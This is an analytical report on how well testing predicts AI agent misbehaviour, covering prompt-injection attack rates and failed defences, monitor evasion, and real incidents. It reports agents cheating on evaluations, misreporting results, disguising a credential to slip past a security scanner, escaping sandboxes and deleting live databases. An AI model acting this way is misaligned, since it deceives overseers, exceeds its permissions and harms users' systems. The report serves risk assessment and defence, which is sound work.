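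When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained nothing about the cheating. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Cheating also affects capability tests, because a model that steals the answer seems more skilled than it is. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

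AISI's method avoids the artificial temptations of a planned experiment, but its results still come from hacking exercises. An agent's rate of overreach in real use depends on how often it meets a temptation and how often it then acts on it. Siren and the simulations measure only how often it acts. If a model did so 1% of the time, a company running a million office tasks would have ten incidents if one task in 1,000 contained a temptation, but a thousand if one in ten did.

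### Are newer models really better?

The best evidence that newer models are improving is their scores for biased reasoning, which Anthropic had not been watching closely. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times on models going back to the Claude 4 series. Most of the older models had median scores between 5 and 7 out of 10, where 1 is best, and Mythos 5 had 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both scored 1. Anthropic had trained those two models before it had this test, so it could not have tuned them to pass it. Most of the resampled transcripts also show the improvement, as does Siren for later models.

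Some of the apparent progress depends on comparing new models with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers an outlier. In the simulated hacking task, Mythos 5.1 looks much better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6, a much older model. Future scores will also be harder to interpret. Anthropic now runs its three simulations before every release, and is adding impossible tasks to training and rewarding models for stopping. Both steps are sensible, but they make training more like the tests, so a later model may do well partly because it has practised on similar problems.

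Newer models are also more likely to act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

The comparisons between models and between instructions are still more trustworthy than any single low rate. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulated software work. In Siren, which uses working sandboxes with real weaknesses, it made unjustified use of outside resources in 12.7% of scenarios. Anthropic also disclosed in the model's system card that, before release, an outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but the simulation results alone would have suggested that it could not happen.

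## Experiments on whether outsiders can manipulate agents that hold credentials

An agent that never exceeds its scope on its own can still do damage if an outsider takes control of it. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX did this in June 2026 to several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. In July, four research teams successfully attacked AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to one flaw. Criminals are also developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

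### Why prompt injection works

The invoice assistant's model receives its instructions and a supplier's email in the same block of text. The harness can label each part, but the labels are only more text, and the model can ignore them. A well-built database, by contrast, receives commands and customers' names through separate channels, so nothing a customer types as a name can run as a command. Vachhani (2026) points out in *When Guardrails Fail* that language models began as systems for predicting the next piece of text, not for telling trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

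Developers train models to follow the owner's instructions and disregard a stranger's, and this usually works. But the assistant cannot disregard everything in a supplier's email, because an invoice is a kind of instruction to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date. The assistant has to act on genuine invoices and reject fakes, and a good fake can fool an experienced bookkeeper too.

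An indirect prompt injection is an attack hidden in material the agent retrieves, as Salbego (2026) explains in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The indirect figure is more relevant to a company that lets an agent read its mail.

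### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. A useful office assistant tends to meet all three conditions. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

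Browser agents are even more exposed. Anthropic says attackers can hide instructions in web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts, and can exploit the agent's ability to click, download files and fill in forms.

A write credential also lets an attacker do harm without extracting any data. If the assistant can pay bills, the attacker may want only one payment to the wrong account. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would help protect the mailbox but would not prevent that payment. A credential that can pay only existing suppliers would block it even if the injection succeeded.

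### Two ways to score an attack

Testers give an agent a real task and plant a hostile instruction in something it will read. Suppose they run the invoice assistant 100 times with a malicious email in its inbox. It pays the attacker in 3 runs, pays the right bills and does nothing else in 80, and stops or bungles the job in 17. The attack success rate is 3%, and the assistant's success rate on its real task while under attack is 80%. Testers need both figures because an assistant that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

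AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both. It gives an agent office tasks with simulated tools, such as email and banking, and hides instructions in the data the tools return. Researchers can write new attacks for it, but many who proposed defences tested them only against the attacks included in the benchmark, and reported that almost none of those attacks succeeded.

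### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original tests of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, which try a text, observe how the system responds, revise the text and try again. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

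One defence, called Spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained on examples of attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attack 96%.

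Separate detectors, which screen text for signs of an attack, did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Detectors have trouble recognising an injection that looks like a routine business request, and stricter settings block more legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

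The attackers in these experiments had ample computing power and, against the detectors, could see how confident the detector was after each attempt. A criminal writing to a company's mailbox would get much less feedback, so the results don't predict how often these defences would fail in an office. But they show that a low score against a fixed list of attacks is almost worthless as evidence, since defences with scores of 1% and 2% failed badly once someone wrote attacks specifically for them.

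Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On the scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in 100%, compared with 69% for the search. OpenAI later found the reverse with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). The two comparisons used different scenarios and targets, so they don't measure progress exactly. But a developer can now run an attacker of this strength before every release without recruiting hundreds of people.

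Researchers have since mostly accepted the case for adaptive testing. Anthropic warns in its card for Mythos 5.1 that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it uses an adaptive tool made by Gray Swan in its coding tests. But Anthropic points out that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection.

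Collecting more attacks may not fix the problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection can consist mostly of one attack in many wordings, so the number of attacks a model resisted is weak evidence that it is secure unless testers removed near-duplicates.

### Results from 2026

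The largest set of human attacks comes from public competitions run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the main developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The two government institutes also receive the full data. So far they have mainly helped build the test, and the published success rates come from Gray Swan and the developers.

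Benchmarks built from such competitions have largely replaced AgentDojo in testing frontier models. TechFeed reports that an earlier one, Agent Red Teaming, soon became too easy for Claude models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives an attack success rate after 100 attempts of 4.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% for Gemini models. Gray Swan's current benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that worked on several models in the competitions. Against Claude Fable 5.1, they succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-performing model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

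Fable 5.1's score is impressive, but the benchmark uses fixed attacks that people wrote against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that were recent targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to those models make them look worse. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means a new model never faces attacks tailored to it on this benchmark.

The score also depends on how recent the attacks are. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, The Decoder reported. The Mythos 5.1 card lists 4.8% for Opus 5, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks. Anthropic had also begun running the test with its blocking classifiers on, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise. Still, a customer who relied on the original figure would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

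When one of those classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs, so the coding result reflects both models. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks about as well as Fable 5.1 did, so the substitution did not distort the score much.

Adaptive attacks produced more uneven results. In a coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. When it worked through a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. A bank therefore could not use the coding result to judge an agent that operates its accounting software through a desktop. In the browser, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's later comparison. No browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios.

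OpenAI's published tests have changed too. For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI gave a single score for resistance to known attacks that arrive through connected services. The model scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model, so the failure rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. By August, OpenAI was using GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.6. TechRepublic stresses that the resulting percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

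The table gives the main results by type of attacker. Unless it says otherwise, the Claude figures exclude safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

| Agent tested | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 frontier models | Tools, coding and computer use | Human | 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 1 | 0.1% |
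| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 15 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop | Adaptive | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical desktop | Adaptive | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Adaptive | 1 | 31.5%; 0.5% with safeguards |

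The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a later result for adaptive attacks in coding, according to Digital Applied (2026). With 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the probability of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99.9% after 1,000.

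By the same formula, a developer would need to reduce p to about 1 in 100,000 to keep the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds below 1%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, about 70 times that rate.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt, from which the formula predicts 79% after eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The likely reason is that some scenarios were easy to break and others held no matter how often the attacker tried. An average therefore overstates the long-run risk to a company whose agent resembles a resistant scenario, and understates the immediate risk to a company whose agent resembles an easy one.

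Whether failures are independent matters less when an attacker sends the same email to many companies, because an email with a 0.1% success rate will hijack one agent in a thousand on average either way. An attacker can also buy access to a popular agent, test emails on it privately and send only the one that worked best. That email's success rate could be far above the average in a system card. Private testing also weakens Anthropic's argument about detection, because the victim sees only the final attempt.

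### Can a developer test its way to safety?

Developers argue that a model does not have to resist every attack alone. In Claude Code, one layer flags text that looks like an injection before the model acts on it, and the automatic mode's classifier reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also combines several measures, including Spotlighting and a detector. On this view, some risk remains, as it does with human staff who open malicious attachments, but a company can accept it if it is small enough. PYMNTS describes even the 1% rate that Anthropic reported for an earlier browser agent as a meaningful risk.

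How much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose 1% of attacks get past the model and each of two further layers misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. If both layers also miss every attack that gets past the model, 1 in 100 gets through. A fake email from a supplier announcing a new bank account could well get past the model and both layers, because the email and the resulting payment both look routine. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several protections combined. Anthropic's own results vary widely. Safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, but cut the success rate of desktop attacks on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

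Sceptics reply that no test score can justify giving an agent both powerful credentials and text from strangers. Willison (2026) holds a moderate version of this view. In one challenge, some 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email agent failed, and Willison agreed that developers' training seems to have made injection much harder. Willison still advised against using such an agent anywhere that a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts do not guarantee that the next attacker will fail. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that an evaluation can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is sound. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

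The sceptics have the better argument about the most powerful credentials. A low attack success rate is a good reason to prefer one model to another, and may be enough to justify letting an agent draft replies or sort a mailbox, where somebody can undo a mistake. It does little to justify letting the agent move large sums based on an email, because the rate describes past attackers, and the next one may try much harder if a single success is valuable enough. Human staff can be fooled too, but they differ from one another, while a message that fools one copy of an agent is likely to fool thousands of others.

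Better tests would narrow the disagreement. Most published figures are for a model in a test environment, but customers use a complete product with its own harness and permissions. Gray Swan is running a three-week public contest with large prizes for prompt injections that work against agents' production harnesses. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

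Some engineers would rather not depend on the model's judgement at all. In Microsoft's FIDES approach, the harness tracks where each piece of information came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. For the invoice assistant, a rule could require a person's approval before an account number that arrived by email goes into a payment order. Testers would then have to check that the harness enforces the rule, which is a more ordinary software problem than predicting what a model will do with every email anyone might write.

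## What has been observed in agents already in use

Testers have to guess which situations an agent will meet. Once it is in use, staff and customers give it real tasks that involve live accounts and were not designed to tempt it into misbehaving. But nobody controls the conditions, and outsiders learn only of failures that somebody noticed and reported.

### METR's 44 incidents

For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain lasting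 power.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now's newsletter commentary on METR's report, stresses that these agents have broad permissions and work on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models.

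METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases that METR collected for the report and has since updated. In each, an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention, so honest mistakes don't count. METR also left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The cases came from four places:

- 18 from METR's own capability evaluations;
- 21 from Anthropic's system cards;
- 3 from an OpenAI blog post;
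- 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR believes that most of the 24 published cases happened in real use. At most 26 of all 44 cases did. METR chose its own 18 as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions in which agents had cheated. It found the published cases by having an AI agent search public documents, and it included every incident described in enough detail. The collection therefore can't show which company's models behave worst. Anthropic accounts for almost half of the cases because it described its incidents, and a company that published nothing would not have added any.

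METR scored each case for overreach, such as breaking out of a sandbox or using resources the agent was not meant to have, and for deception, such as lying to the user or discouraging questions. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the scoring, and it was also the agent that misbehaved in seven of the cases.

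No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. These findings are encouraging, but they partly reflect how METR found the cases, since an incident would have been unlikely to reach a system card if the agent had successfully erased the evidence.

### OpenAI's paused model

The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to publish a benchmark result was a general-purpose system built to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

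OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people working on the benchmark had already read it. Several later record-setting entries cited the model's method. This leak was harmless, but if the model had posted a customer's records, closing the post would not have made them private again.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover those solutions from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and said so openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

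OpenAI's existing tests suited shorter tasks, and its safeguards tended to check one action at a time. Steps that each look acceptable can still lead to something the user would never have approved, so OpenAI needed to monitor the whole sequence.

Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as a run went on. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. The weak point is that the user, who wants the work finished, decides whether an alert was a false alarm.

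OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model did not always repeat the same action in a replay. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a machine had disappeared. It logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues, without a good reason. It failed to enter the colleagues' machines, but it might have succeeded at a company with weaker barriers between employees, which would have made the same behaviour more serious.

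This case supports staged access fairly well. Staff found the failures before any customer could, and OpenAI reports that models which improved on the new evaluations also behaved more safely in use. But it reflects poorly on the earlier tests, because the model already had access when it failed. OpenAI had also applied the lesson narrowly. On 20 July, the day it published its account, its staff linked other agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Those agents were working in a hacking evaluation that OpenAI's monitors did not cover.

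### Customers' agents and live systems

Replit sells an agent that builds software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database while the investor Jason Lemkin was using it under a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent was doing development work but could also write to the data the finished application used. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, and he then recovered the data by hand. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. The Stack dismissed the incident as largely a social media storm, because Replit had backups and Lemkin had believed the agent.

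Amazon's case did more damage and is more disputed. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people told the Financial Times, in a report relayed by The Decoder, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". An AWS spokesperson quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI.

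Amazon is right that the agent could not have deleted a working system without the permissions it had, but the permissions don't explain why it chose to. The deletion required both the permissions and that choice, so Amazon could have reduced the risk by fixing either one.

In April 2026, an agent working for a customer of Railway, a hosting company, found a credential stored on the customer's computer and used it to delete a live database, which nobody had asked it to do. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The credential gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway offered narrower ones, but the process for creating a credential didn't make clear which to choose. The agent used an older deletion method that took effect immediately, whereas a deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. The backups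 also seemed to be gone, but Railway recovered all the data. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion method.

In the last case, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and wiped it in July 2026, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

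| Case | What the agent could reach | Result | A test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database, from a development session | Customer recovered the data | A long session with a standing order to change nothing |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | A live system, through an engineer's permissions | Reported 13-hour interruption | A repair task with approvals off and deletion possible |
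| Railway customer, April 2026 | A whole account, through a credential it found | Railway recovered the data | A routine task with a stray credential in reach |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | A live database, with unrestricted rights | Partial data loss | Two similar databases, only one of them a test copy |

These tests would not be hard to build. Anthropic's Siren already leaves stray credentials within an agent's reach, and OpenAI's workplace tests include items that are easy to confuse. But testers would need to give the agent the same permissions that customers do. Kiro pauses for approval in its default setting, so a test in that setting would have found nothing wrong.

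Even a good test result would leave some risk once customers run an agent often enough. In all four cases, a narrower credential would have prevented the deletion, and in Railway's case, a delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. These measures work even if testers didn't anticipate the situation.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for agents, so it has an interest in finding such cases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased the finished edit of a television season.

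### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. They used one of Binance's own AI tools in the process. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Constantin (2026) relays the company's incident report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they invited one of those colleagues to interviews at a company that did not exist, and sent a coding test containing malicious software. On 20 October they used the colleague's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of the systems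 of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

Accounts of the theft differ on how much the AI tool mattered. Constantin writes in the opening sentence that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets. In the article's timeline, however, they used it to reach two developers and later carried out the theft with stolen credentials. Landymore (2026) gives AI a still larger role in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI what to write.

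Ori Segal, who runs a security company, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thinks the only new element was that the victim's AI tool helped the attackers. The rest was a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model".

The timeline supports Segal. The attackers went through the tool, and Binance had given it enough access to be useful to them. They also needed several other weaknesses, and with control of one engineer's computer they might have reached the two developers without the tool.

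Pre-release testing of the model would probably not have helped much. If the tool's instructions came from an employee's computer, they may have looked like ordinary requests from an authorised person. A model can't refuse all such requests and still be useful to engineers. Binance could instead have tested the tool by assuming that an attacker already controlled one employee's computer and checking what the tool would let that attacker reach.

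### How often agents misbehave in use

A list of incidents doesn't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without one. Both METR's collection and OpenAI's account of its long-running model have this limitation.

OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes one study that does give a total against which to compare the number of incidents. Researchers examined more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible cases of scheming or closely related behaviour, or about 4 in 1,000. People tend to share conversations in which something striking happened, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The trend is more informative than the rate. Cases increased faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so public interest is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though wider use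 of agents might.

METR's figure is higher but comes from its own tests. METR found that in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Most office work is easier than these tasks and gives an agent less reason to cheat.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in conditions closer to normal use by having it continue past conversations from OpenAI staff's coding work. This replay produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600. If that rate held in live use, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would get about six flags daily. But because Astra only continued existing conversations, the replay could miss problems that build up over days.

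Rates from live monitoring are also easy to misread. Suppose a monitor flags 100 sessions in a million, and staff find that 80 of the flags are false alarms. That leaves 20 real cases, but if the monitor misses half of all real cases, the true total is 40. A developer who publishes only the 20 confirmed cases makes the agent look twice as safe as it is, and customers would learn little from the 100 flags alone. Counting by session also ignores how long each session lasts. A five-minute correction to a spreadsheet and a three-day research run each count as one session, but the long run gives the agent many more chances to go wrong.

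### Does a short list of disasters show that testing works?

Companies have let agents work on live systems for well over a year, and the known damage is modest compared with the amount of use. One argument is that customers would have found out by now if testing regularly let dangerous models through. The cases in this section give that argument some support. Customers got all their data back in two of the four deletions. Segal thinks the Binance thieves needed a model for only one step. People with too much access also delete things they shouldn't, and Amazon said of Kiro that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same problem.

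The public hears about only some failures. The Kiro outage became known because four people spoke to a newspaper, and two companies would share incidents with METR only anonymously. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's file has a personal reason not to report it, because doing so means admitting to a job search. An employee who gave an agent an administrator's password against company rules has a similar reason. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

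Companies themselves also miss failures. One of Anthropic's models broke into a stranger's machine during a test, and nobody at the company read the record for about seven months. All four customer cases are deletions, which people notice quickly because something stops working. People are less likely to notice when an agent copies a confidential file to the wrong place, because everything keeps working.

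Monitors reduce this problem but don't remove it. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, and that current models would therefore find it very hard to evade them. This holds only while models keep writing out their plans. According to METR's *Updates*, the group warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

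A good record may also describe models that customers no longer use. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when the sandbox blocked them, but its long-running model got through, so months of safe use of the earlier models would have been a poor guide to the new one. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Customers may also give an agent access to things its record doesn't cover. For example, someone whose agent has handled a mailbox well for six months may decide to trust it with a bank account.

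An agent's good record isn't due only to testing, either. Railway's customer was saved by backups after the agent had already made its mistake. Approval prompts and narrow permissions presumably prevent many other accidents. If a company's agent has never caused a disaster, these protections may be the reason, and removing them because of that record could lead to one.

Even so, current models with ordinary permissions probably cause large, visible losses only rarely in routine office and coding work, because frequent losses would be hard to hide across so many companies. A company can reasonably give weight to that when the work is easy to check and undo. The record is much weaker evidence about quiet leaks or about a model released last week, and it is weakest for credentials that can move large sums at once. The Binance thieves emptied the first five wallets in four minutes, so a company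 that waits for experience to reveal such a failure would learn of it after the money was gone.

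## How much a clean test result can prove

A company would like testing to rule out a serious failure before real use, because by the time it discovers one in use, it can be too late. But even if the invoice assistant never exceeds its scope in 3,000 runs in a perfectly realistic simulated office, it could still fail many times in real use.

### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the probability that the assistant fails in a single run. It gets through one run without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, so the bound is

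p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 1 failure in 1,000. A developer whose customers run a million sessions a day could therefore still have up to about 1,000 failures a day.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or zero. "95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

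| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day in a million sessions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Published tests tend to be near the top of this table. For example, no browser attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

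Very small tests can miss even common failures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from a point partway through the July incident at AISI, with simulated tools. They added an instruction not to attack to the model's summary of its earlier work, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). If that is the true rate, a tester who ran only five samples would have about an even chance of seeing no attack.

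### How agents break the assumptions

The formula works only if the runs are independent, testers notice every failure, and the system and its tasks are the same in the test as in use.

Testers often get a large number of runs by repeating a smaller number of scenarios. Suppose the company's 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 30 repeats each. If an assistant that behaves well once in a scenario always does so, the company has only 100 independent results, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the repeats agree only partly, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r measures how strongly those runs agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With r at 0.2, the 3,000 runs count as about 440 independent runs, and the ceiling is roughly 0.7%.

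Agents can also influence one another, as OpenAI's did through their message board. When they do, testers should count groups instead of agents. Ten clean trials of 1,000 agents each include 10,000 agent runs but provide only ten independent results, which are compatible with trouble in up to 26% of groups.

If testers notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, so 3,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 500. Detection is a weakness in testing agents. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases, and Anthropic's monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the July incident.

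People can miss failures too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's account of its work looked honest, so peralice suspected the grader of errors. On closer reading, the model had reported numbers that differed materially from those in its code.

Finally, a count of clean runs strictly applies only to the model version tested, so it starts again at zero with each new version. OpenAI and Anthropic now replace their flagship models about every ten or eleven weeks. The previous model's record is still some evidence if the two models are similar, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

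### Failures out of how many runs?

Low failure rates are as hard to interpret as clean results, because they depend on which runs the tester counts. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six bad ones, or about 1 in 23,500. But Claude may not have had an open connection in every run, and in some it may never have got stuck and looked elsewhere for the flag. A model that solves its task quickly has little reason to attack an outsider, so including thousands of such runs lowers the failure rate without making the model any safer. If only 600 of the runs offered a real opportunity, the rate among those would be 1%.

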